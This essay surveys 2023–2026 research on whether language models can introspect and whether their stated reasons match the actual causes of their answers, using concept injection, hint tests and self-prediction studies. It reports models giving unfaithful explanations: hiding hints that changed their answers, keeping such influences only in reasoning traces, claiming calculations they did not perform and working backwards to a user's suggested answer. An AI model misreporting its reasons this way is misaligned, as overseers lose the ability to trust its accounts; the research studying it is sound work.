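*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) counts a model's description of its own internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model claims knowledge it doesn't have |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different description | A model correctly calls itself a language model, but only because training taught it to |
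| Internality | The state influences the description inside the network, without going through text the model has written | A model rereads its own strange replies and works out that someone has tampered with it |
| Metacognitive representation | The network registers that it is in the state before it reports this | A model begins "I am thinking about" and an urge to write "love" completes the sentence |

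The last criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey has only indirect evidence for it. He asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. A tendency to write "love" would not by itself make the model answer "yes", so the model needs some further step that detects that the tendency is unusual.

### Injecting a concept

To check whether a report is grounded, researchers have to know what state the model is in. Concept injection solves this problem by creating the state:

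1. Researchers prompt the model with "Tell me about bread" and record the activations in one layer just before it replies. They subtract the average activations for many other words, which leaves a list of numbers, v, that roughly represents bread.
2. In a new conversation, they tell the model that they can inject thoughts into its network and that they will do so in only some trials. They then ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
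3. As the model processes the question and answers it, they replace the layer's activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the injection.
4. They hold the same conversation without the injection and count how often the model claims to detect something anyway.

At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the thought before writing the injected word, so it couldn't have worked out the answer from its own text. None of the finished Claude models raised a false alarm in 100 control trials. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3 per cent would have only about a 5 per cent chance of raising none in 100 trials, so false alarms can't explain the 20 per cent.

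When Lindsey injected the same concepts before unrelated questions whose answer was no, the model did not say yes more often. This is evidence against the possibility that injection simply made the model more likely to say yes. The model still failed in most trials. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it denied detecting anything but said that the ocean remained calm. It also described how some injected thoughts felt, though Lindsey warns that it may have made up these details.

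### How training changes the answer

Detection depends heavily on a model's training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that before post-training, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not the researchers had injected one. The finished model detected fewer injections but raised no false alarms. In OLMo 3.1, whose developers have published versions from each stage of training, this ability first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and fine-tuning on good answers alone did not produce it.

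Macar and colleagues traced detection to a circuit with two stages. Features in the later stage produce "no" by default, and features in the earlier stage suppress them in response to an injection. This default seems to come partly from training models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that controls refusals, detection rose from 11 to 64 per cent. A model's denial that it has internal states is therefore weak evidence too, since it may have learned to give that answer whether or not it is true.

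Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a model could detect an injection that had already ended. They injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking the model about it. The wording of the first exchange was fixed, so the only trace of the injection was in the numbers the network had stored while processing that exchange. The model almost always answered no until the researchers added a document explaining how a model might access such stored information.

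| Model and condition | "Yes" after an injection | "Yes" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (must also name the concept) | About 20% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B before post-training | About 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B, finished | 11% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, finished, refusals suppressed | 64% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, injection already over | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The same, with the explanatory document | 39.9% | 0.8% |

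The Qwen figures are the probabilities the model gave to "yes", and the others are shares of trials. The methods also differed in other ways, so the table doesn't reliably show which model introspects best. Comparing the two rates in each row is more useful.

The document barely changed Qwen's false-alarm rate, so it did not simply teach the model to say yes. In late layers, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100 per cent, but the last two or three layers reduced it, so the signal was present inside the network without being visible in the answer. But the same document lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75 to 38 per cent, so a prompt that brings out the ability in one model can hide it in another.

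*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports a larger set of negative results. Ferrara altered internal components of eight smaller models and asked each model whether anything had changed. The probability that a report from an altered run would rank above one from an unaltered run was 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5. In the two models he checked with a linear probe, the probe detected the changes from the same activations with 75 to 96 per cent accuracy. A model trained to report such changes got all 200 test trials right. The models without this training therefore had the information but didn't use it in their answers. Ferrara's largest model had 15 billion parameters and many of his alterations didn't involve concepts, so his findings don't conflict with Lindsey's. But the result makes it unsafe to assume that models in general can report what happens inside them.

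### Detecting a change or knowing what it is

A model can detect an injected concept without being able to identify it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that open models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, typically something common and concrete such as "apple". In such a report, "I detect a thought" may be grounded while "about apples" is a guess. In Qwen, however, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could often tell which of nine concepts they had injected by reading the model's answers from a late layer. Those answers identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread".

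In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten marked words, or nowhere, and asked the model to give the position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use its own earlier text as a clue. On average, Gemma 3 12B found the right position in 66 per cent of trials, Qwen3 4B in 54 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B in 44 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for choosing a position at random. These figures are for concepts that had done well in a preliminary test. The answers also depended on how the positions were labelled. When nothing had been injected, Llama correctly answered "none" 70 per cent of the time if the labels were digits in order, but only 13 per cent if the digits were shuffled.

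Zou and colleagues then traced the reports to attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another. Gate heads influence whether the model reports any position, and one or two router heads in a later layer help select which position it reports. When the researchers injected a concept at one word but redirected the router heads to another, the model most often named the word the heads had been redirected to. This is good evidence that the reports are grounded, because the researchers could change a report by changing the mechanism that produces it.

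The task may be easier than it looks, however. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected patterns into OLMo 3 32B's activations at one of nine sentences and tested whether the model could identify which one. Very early in training, a linear probe could identify the sentence from the activations 98 per cent of the time, although the model's own answers were no better than guessing. By the end of pre-training, the model was right 90 per cent of the time. Even on a network with random weights, the probe was right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. A strong injection evidently leaves a trace that spreads through almost any network of this design. Learning to read that trace is a real ability, but it doesn't imply that the model can inspect the rest of its processing.

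### Internal tampering or a strange prompt?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the standard experiment can't show whether a model detects that its activations were altered or only that something is unusual, because both are true in exactly the same trials. They added a condition in which they left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had done well on the original test, often classified these trials as injected thoughts. The researchers then asked the models to choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and neither. Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered "neither".

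*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports a related confusion in models that process both images and text. In some conditions, a model described an injected concept as something visible in the picture.

Lindsey had partly anticipated this problem. He injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. Opus 4.1 could often do both, so the injection had not simply replaced what it read. But Lindsey did not ask the model to say whether a strange state came from the prompt or from tampering. Singh and colleagues could not run their test on Claude.

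Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal anomaly is a form of introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. This seems right if the claim is only that a model can detect some of its own states. A person can notice feeling strange without knowing whether the cause is a fever or bad news. Singh and colleagues accept that a system might monitor its states without knowing where they came from. Their stronger objection is that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number inside the network got too large. Its reports would be accurate and grounded, but nothing in the rule would represent the system's thoughts as thoughts. The circuits researchers have found are more complicated than this rule, but nobody has shown that they represent thoughts as thoughts.

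### "Did you mean to say that?"

One of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing the claim "I chose this". He showed Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the reply himself, with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say it, the model usually apologised and called it an accident. But if he injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, the model was much more likely to claim that the reply was intentional, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

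Injecting a different word had less effect, and injecting "bread" after the reply did not produce the same change. The model's answer therefore depended partly on what its network had represented before the reply. This is better evidence than the elephant poem because the injection did not appear in the text, so nothing would have led a model that only imitated people explaining themselves to answer differently.

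Yet the claim of intention was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word. The model seems to treat an earlier representation of a word as a sign that it meant to say that word. Ferrara cites experiments in which people made a comparable mistake, failing to notice that someone had swapped the outcome of their choice. The sign may be reliable in ordinary use, since a model that represents bread before saying "bread" usually produced the word itself. But if the backup assistant said "I meant to keep the folder", the statement might show only that "keep" was active in its network beforehand, which would also be true if keeping files were a habit.

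### Does a model know itself better than others do?

Another approach compares a model with an outside observer. A model has privileged access to its own states if it can know something about them that an observer with the same visible evidence could not. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own behaviour, such as the second character of its reply to a given prompt. They trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama, then tested both models on new types of prompt without letting them write out their reasoning.

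| Model whose behaviour they predicted | Its own predictions | The other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% correct | 31.8% correct (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% correct | 36.6% correct (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the difference can't come from one of them being more capable. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about the model itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 22 per cent. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by simulation, computing the reply internally and then reading off the second character. This would explain why the models were bad at predicting details of long replies, such as the name of a story's main character.

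The advantage also disappeared in a test of more practical importance, which was whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this correctly 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that similar models behave alike, and that a model such as Llama is most similar to itself. A model might therefore predict its own behavior best without any special access to its internal states, just as an identical twin might predict your answers better than a stranger. To account for this, they included models that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

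They measured how strongly each model favoured one sentence over another, for example a grammatical sentence S₁ over an ungrammatical S₂, as

Δ = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the whole sentence. They also asked each model which sentence was better. A model with privileged access should give answers that match its own Δ more closely than its twin's. Across 21 models, they found no such advantage once they had allowed for similarity.

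The two experiments are compatible, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song and colleagues did not. But a nearly identical model would have predicted Llama's behavior much better than GPT-4o did. Even if self-simulation is privileged access, a model could do it without being aware of any internal state. Similarly, a person can find out whether they would laugh at a joke by hearing it, without knowing why they laugh.

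### The dispute about temperature

Comșa and Shanahan use a looser definition. They count a report as introspective if it is accurate and the state it describes helped cause it. Their example is a model's temperature setting, which controls randomness and has no human equivalent, so a model can't answer by copying human self-descriptions. They asked Gemini 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents" and answered "high".

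The temperature affected the sentence, which the model then used to judge the temperature. Comșa and Shanahan defend calling this introspection by citing theories that people also learn about their own minds by interpreting what they do.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) compares this to taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer. The paper therefore requires introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation.

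They then tested the example on four newer models at temperatures from 0 to 2, asking for either a "factual" or a "crazy" sentence. The models nearly always reported a low temperature after a factual sentence and a high one after a crazy sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, they compared each model's judgement of its own temperature with judgements by other models that saw the same prompt and sentence. The model that wrote the sentence did no better than the others, and none did better than guessing.

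In principle, a model could judge its own temperature better than another model could. A program applies the temperature after the network has calculated the probabilities, so the network can't read the setting directly. But the model could compare the tokens in its sentence with the probabilities it had given them, and detect that the program kept picking unlikely ones. Another model would have less evidence because its probabilities would be different. The models evidently didn't make this comparison, or didn't make it well.

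The dispute is partly about what "introspection" means, but these results count against the temperature example even on the looser definition, which still requires accuracy. Comșa and Shanahan offered their cases as illustrations and did not measure how often Gemini was right. Even an accurate judgement of temperature would fail Lindsey's internality criterion, because it relies on text that the model has already written. Rereading its own text may help a model catch mistakes, but the resulting judgement would be no better evidence of self-knowledge than another model's judgement of the same text.

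### From noticing a state to choosing in light of it

Reflective choice requires a system to assess its own reasons and goals. A system that could not detect any of its internal states would have to do this by observing its own behaviour. The injection experiments make it plausible that some models can detect some of their states more directly, though unreliably. But the states they detect are mostly artificial. Rubin and colleagues' main injection, for example, was four times the size of the network's normal activations. A desire to please the user would presumably affect the backup assistant's decision without producing such unusually large activations.

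A state can also influence a model's behaviour without appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a representation of pain that changed how a model behaved. Researchers could still detect the representation at the point where the model formed its answer, and could train the model to name it without error. Without that training, the model rarely reported it more often than in matched control runs, and never by more than 2.2 percentage points.

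Reflection also requires control over internal states. Lindsey found that when he told a model to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence, it represented aquariums more strongly than when he told it not to. But that instruction named the concept. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gave four models a harder task, in which they had to raise a score while repeating one fixed sentence. The score came from a hidden property of their activations, such as how positively they represented the sentence. Over 50 attempts, the models showed no reliable control. The measured positivity sometimes rose, but it also rose when the scores were random.

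Even a model that can detect an influence may go along with it. Zou and colleagues cite Rivera and Africa's finding that a model's ability to detect steering is separate from its ability to resist it. A test of reflective choice would therefore have to check whether detecting an influence affects the model's decision. Researchers could strengthen the backup assistant's representation of pleasing the user just before someone asks it to delete the folder, then check whether it notices and discounts this influence. In other runs, they could strengthen its representation of the folder as the only copy, which is a good reason to refuse. An assistant that merely resisted any unusual state would discount both influences, while one that assessed its reasons would discount only the first.

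## Stated reasons compared with actual causes

When the backup assistant says that it kept the folder because the firm has no other copy, it makes a claim about what caused its decision. The explanation is faithful if it names the actual cause. A tester can check this without inspecting the network's internals, by changing the factor that the assistant named and seeing whether the decision changes. A tester can also add an influence and see whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose the assistant agrees to delete an old folder, but refuses once the tester adds a note that the head of IT is fond of the folder. If the assistant explains its refusal only by the risk of losing data, it has left out the note that changed its decision.

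### Hints that models follow without saying so

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts for models such as GPT-3.5. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models gave other reasons for their choices. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) describes similar tests on models trained by reinforcement learning to write reasoning traces. One question asked which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. A model that had correctly answered "Mississippian" was then asked again, with a note that a Stanford professor thought the answer was "Hohokam". If it switched, another model judged whether its reasoning described the professor's opinion as the cause, rather than merely repeating the opinion.

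The table shows how often models' stated reasons included a cue that had changed their answer. The black square marked the correct answer in a series of example questions, then a possibly wrong answer in the real question.

| Cue | Qwen (QwQ-32B) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best model without this training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| Black square | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
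| Long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |

When a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", hardly any model that changed its answer gave the user's doubt as the reason.

Some explanations that leave out the cue are still faithful, because 1 to 5 per cent of answers changed even without a cue. Suppose 10 answers in 100 switch to the professor's option, and one of them would have switched anyway. A faithful explanation of that one answer would not mention the professor. But such cases could not explain why DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1, acknowledged the professor's influence only 7 per cent of the time.

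Training on ratings may teach models to leave such causes out. Chua and Evans used GPT-4o to grade responses, in place of the graders that developers use in training, and its grades strongly favored the responses that hid the cue. A confident argument for "Hohokam" looks better than an admission of deferring to a professor, especially if the grader isn't told that the answer has changed.

An influence may also appear in a model's reasoning trace but not in the answer that users read. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open models 498 questions with misleading hints and examined 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint favoured. In 55 per cent of these cases, words connected with the hint appeared only in the trace. They appeared in both the trace and the answer in 32 per cent, only in the answer in 0.5 per cent, and in neither in 12 per cent.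 The trace-only share ranged from 20 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B to 95 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash.

These figures are rough. Young searched for words such as "professor" and "source", so a trace that mentioned the professor only to disagree would count as an acknowledgement. He also didn't require that the model answer differently without the hint, so the figures include some questions it would have got wrong anyway. Still, a model's trace reveals a lot about its reasons that its final answer leaves out.

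Since a reasoning trace comes before the answer, it can be part of the cause. Researchers test this by cutting the trace short or corrupting it. Young cites a 2023 study in which models could still reach correct answers after such changes, and a 2026 study in which models settled on an answer early but kept writing as if they were still deciding. Traces are also becoming less informative, because the models of 2026 increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A trace with nothing suspicious in it is therefore weak evidence that nothing else affected the decision.

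### A good justification and a false history

Planted hints can only test influences that a tester thinks of and can put in a prompt. If the cause is a process inside the network, researchers have to examine the network itself. For example, when researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the standard method of carrying the 1, but its network had combined estimation with a calculation of the last digit. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of adding.

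Claude's account is a good justification of the answer, since anyone who carries the 1 will get 95 too, but it doesn't describe how Claude got there. Similarly, "this is your only copy" could be an excellent reason to keep the folder even if a habit produced the refusal. So we can learn little about how a model reached a moral verdict from its ability to defend it.

A model's stated reasons sometimes match the actual causes of its answer. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its network represented the step it wrote down, taking the square root of 64. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, and Anthropic found no evidence of it. If the user suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it. This backward reasoning is stronger evidence of an unfaithful explanation than the lack of evidence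 for the cosine calculation, because the researchers' method captures only a fraction of what the network does and could have missed that calculation.

### Supplying what the model said was missing

People often explain why they rejected an option by naming something it lacks. An experimenter can test such a reason by supplying the missing thing. Rastogi (2026) did this with six small open models in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* The candidates were possible answers to quiz questions, such as films or people, each with a short profile. After a model chose one, Rastogi asked it which candidate it had ruled out and what that candidate's profile lacked.

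In one case, Llama 3.1 8B was asked which of two films had the director who died later. Its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving 2010 as the year the director died, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence about Chilean football in the same place didn't change its choice.

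The table counts the cases in which one kind of sentence moved the choice to the rejected candidate and the other did not.

| Test | Cases compared | Only the missing fact moved the choice | Only the irrelevant sentence did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, four candidates | About 380 | 25 | 7 |
| Three other models, four candidates | About 310 | 10 | 6 |
| The first three models, six candidates | About 550 | 32 | 15 |

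Only the first difference, about 5 percentage points, remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The small effect doesn't mean the other stated reasons were false, because supplying a date removes one objection to a candidate, and other objections may also have affected the model's choice.

The strongest result came from adding an irrelevant sentence. With six candidates, this sentence changed the choice in 36 cases only when Rastogi added it to the candidate the model had named, and in 9 cases only when Rastogi added it to one the model had not mentioned. The named candidate was probably the runner-up, so almost any change could switch the decision to it. A tester who gave the backup assistant a second copy and saw its decision change would therefore need to check whether an irrelevant fact about the same folder had the same effect.

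About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were wrong, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. Such an error doesn't prove that the explanation was unfaithful. The model may have overlooked the fact when it chose, in which case the explanation still gave the actual reason for rejecting the candidate.

### Asking a model what would change its answer

A more direct method is to ask a model which change would reverse its decision, then make the change. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models classify film reviews as positive or negative and judge whether one sentence followed from another. Each model then had to edit the text as little as possible so that its own answer would change, and classify the edited version. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success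 rate.

The researchers also asked the models to identify the key evidence for their answer before editing. The edits became smaller and more closely matched the words people had marked as important, but they tended to flip the model's answer less often. Asking for reasons can therefore produce explanations that look better to people but describe the model less accurately.

A model's success at editing a text to flip its own answer is only limited evidence of self-knowledge. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" in a review would reverse almost any reader's opinion of it, so the model could succeed by knowing how reviews work. To test whether it knows something about itself, researchers would have to compare its edits with those of another model trying to flip the same answer.

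### Reports that follow a label

Suggestion can also change what a model reports about itself. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four models an impossible task in which a program rejected every submission, each time for a new reason. With every action, the models had to rate their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They could also use a tool that was described as clearing "processing strain" and returning them to a neutral state, but it only printed a message. In control runs, the tool was described neutrally, as a way to check the system's status.

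| Model | Change in rating after the "relief" tool | Change after the neutral tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |

The task was still impossible after a model used the tool. Ratings still fell for Gemini and Grok when the instructions warned that the tool's wording was cosmetic and told the models to report only on their progress. Opus never used the tool when given the same warning.

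Szeider points out that the reports might still be accurate. A sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain through expectation, and a patient who then reports less pain is telling the truth. The tool's description might likewise have changed something inside the models. The experiment shows that the ratings are a poor guide to how a task is going, but finding out whether they are false would also require measuring the internal state. The experiment also tested reports of states, which may behave differently from reasons for decisions.

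### When explanations help predict behaviour

The best case for models' explanations comes from testing how useful they are for prediction. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reasoned in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do in similar cases. For example, if a model's stated reason for a diagnosis is the patient's age, the observer should expect a different diagnosis for a much older or younger patient.

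They collected answers and explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases in medicine, business and ethics. Five other models then predicted the answer to the second case in each pair, with and without the explanation of the first. If A₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. A rise in accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent would score 0.1/0.3, or 33 per cent. The actual scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so every model's explanations were useful on average.

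Much of this value didn't depend on self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the GPT-5 models' explanations with ones written by models from other families that had given the same answer, the score fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. Models' own explanations had an advantage in all five families, but it could come from similarity rather than self-knowledge. An explanation by a near-identical model might have done as well, and none of the replacements came from such a model.

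Explanations were least useful in ethics, with an average score of 6 per cent. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on. Its stated principle was not to take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. An observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would drive on again. Across the models, about 5 to 15 per cent of explanations misled all five predictors.

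A model's choices also vary by chance, which limits how well any explanation can predict them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because the same model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt. This variation is a good reason to repeat each test many times, but it accounts for only part of the explanations' failure to predict choices. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would score 78 per cent, while the model's own explanations scored 36 per cent.

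### Training models to explain themselves

Developers can train a model to give better explanations if they know which explanations are correct. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, established this by experiment. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint, removed the hint and recorded whether the model's answer changed. They also altered its internal activations and recorded the effect. Then they trained a copy of Qwen and a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to predict these results.

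| Model making the prediction | Exactly right about removing a hint | Exactly right about altering activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 9% | 5% |

Without training, Qwen rarely predicted that a hint had mattered, although it had in about half the cases. Training greatly improved its predictions, and Qwen learned to explain itself better than Llama learned to explain Qwen. But a model may simply be good at explaining any network that works like its own. In another task, models had to describe what features inside Llama 3.1 8B represented. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, did as well as Llama 3.1 8B, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse on most measures.

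Training like this might also produce a new kind of imitation, in which the model memorises explanations of how it used to behave. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found evidence against this in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty for changing that behaviour, but some of it changed anyway. A model that had only memorised explanations would keep giving the old ones. On questions with hints, when the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, Qwen3-8B gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time.

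The explanations also seemed to depend on the same processes as the answers. When Guo and colleagues changed the model's answer by altering its activations, its explanation usually changed too (the correlation was 0.89). In a version trained without the penalty, the correlation was only 0.53, and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new.

This is some of the best evidence that a model's account of itself can be more than a copy of human explanations. But the questions named the cue and asked what would happen without it, so the model only had to judge whether a given factor mattered. That is easier than finding the factor that mattered among everything in a long conversation. If someone asked about the head of IT's note, an assistant with this skill could say whether the note had affected its decision, but it might never mention the note unprompted.

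### People also invent reasons

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by applying general theories about why people do things, which an observer could apply just as well. Claude's description of carrying the 1 looks like the same kind of mistake.

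People will even explain choices that they didn't make. In experiments on "choice blindness", people picked the more attractive of two faces and were then handed the other one by sleight of hand. Rastogi reports that at most 26 per cent noticed the swap and that the rest justified the choice they thought they had made. Chua and Evans ran a similar test on models by writing a wrong answer into the model's side of the conversation and asking it to reconsider. When a model kept the planted answer, its response acknowledged the influence at most 10 per cent of the time. People, like models, sometimes invent explanations, but the two figures measure different things, so they don't show that people know themselves better than models do.

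An invented explanation doesn't show that there was no choice. The shoppers wanted good stockings and would presumably have put back a pair with a hole in it. Position could determine which pair they picked only because the pairs were equally good. The rats in the devaluation experiment responded to a change in the value of their food, though they couldn't explain anything. Goal-directed choice requires that a decision depend on its expected outcome, and a system can meet that condition while being wrong about its own reasons. An accurate explanation doesn't guarantee choice either, since an assistant that refused out of habit could truthfully say, "I always refuse requests like this."

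Understanding the reasons for an action is also partly independent of self-knowledge. The backup assistant could know why a firm needs its records, and answer every question about what would happen without them, but still refuse out of habit. Its explanation would then be evidence that it understands the reasons, but not evidence of what caused the refusal.

Reflective choice is more vulnerable, because a system that is wrong about its reasons will assess the wrong ones. Suppose the assistant kept the folder to please the head of IT but believes it was protecting the firm's data. It might examine its concern for the data, approve of it and never examine its wish to please. People often face the same problem and can partly overcome it with outside evidence. A shopper who learned about the stockings experiment could shuffle the pairs before choosing. Someone could likewise show the assistant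 a record of its decisions, in which its refusals follow the head of IT's notes. If it then stopped giving weight to the notes but still protected folders that had no other copy, it would have corrected a reason that it could not detect on its own.
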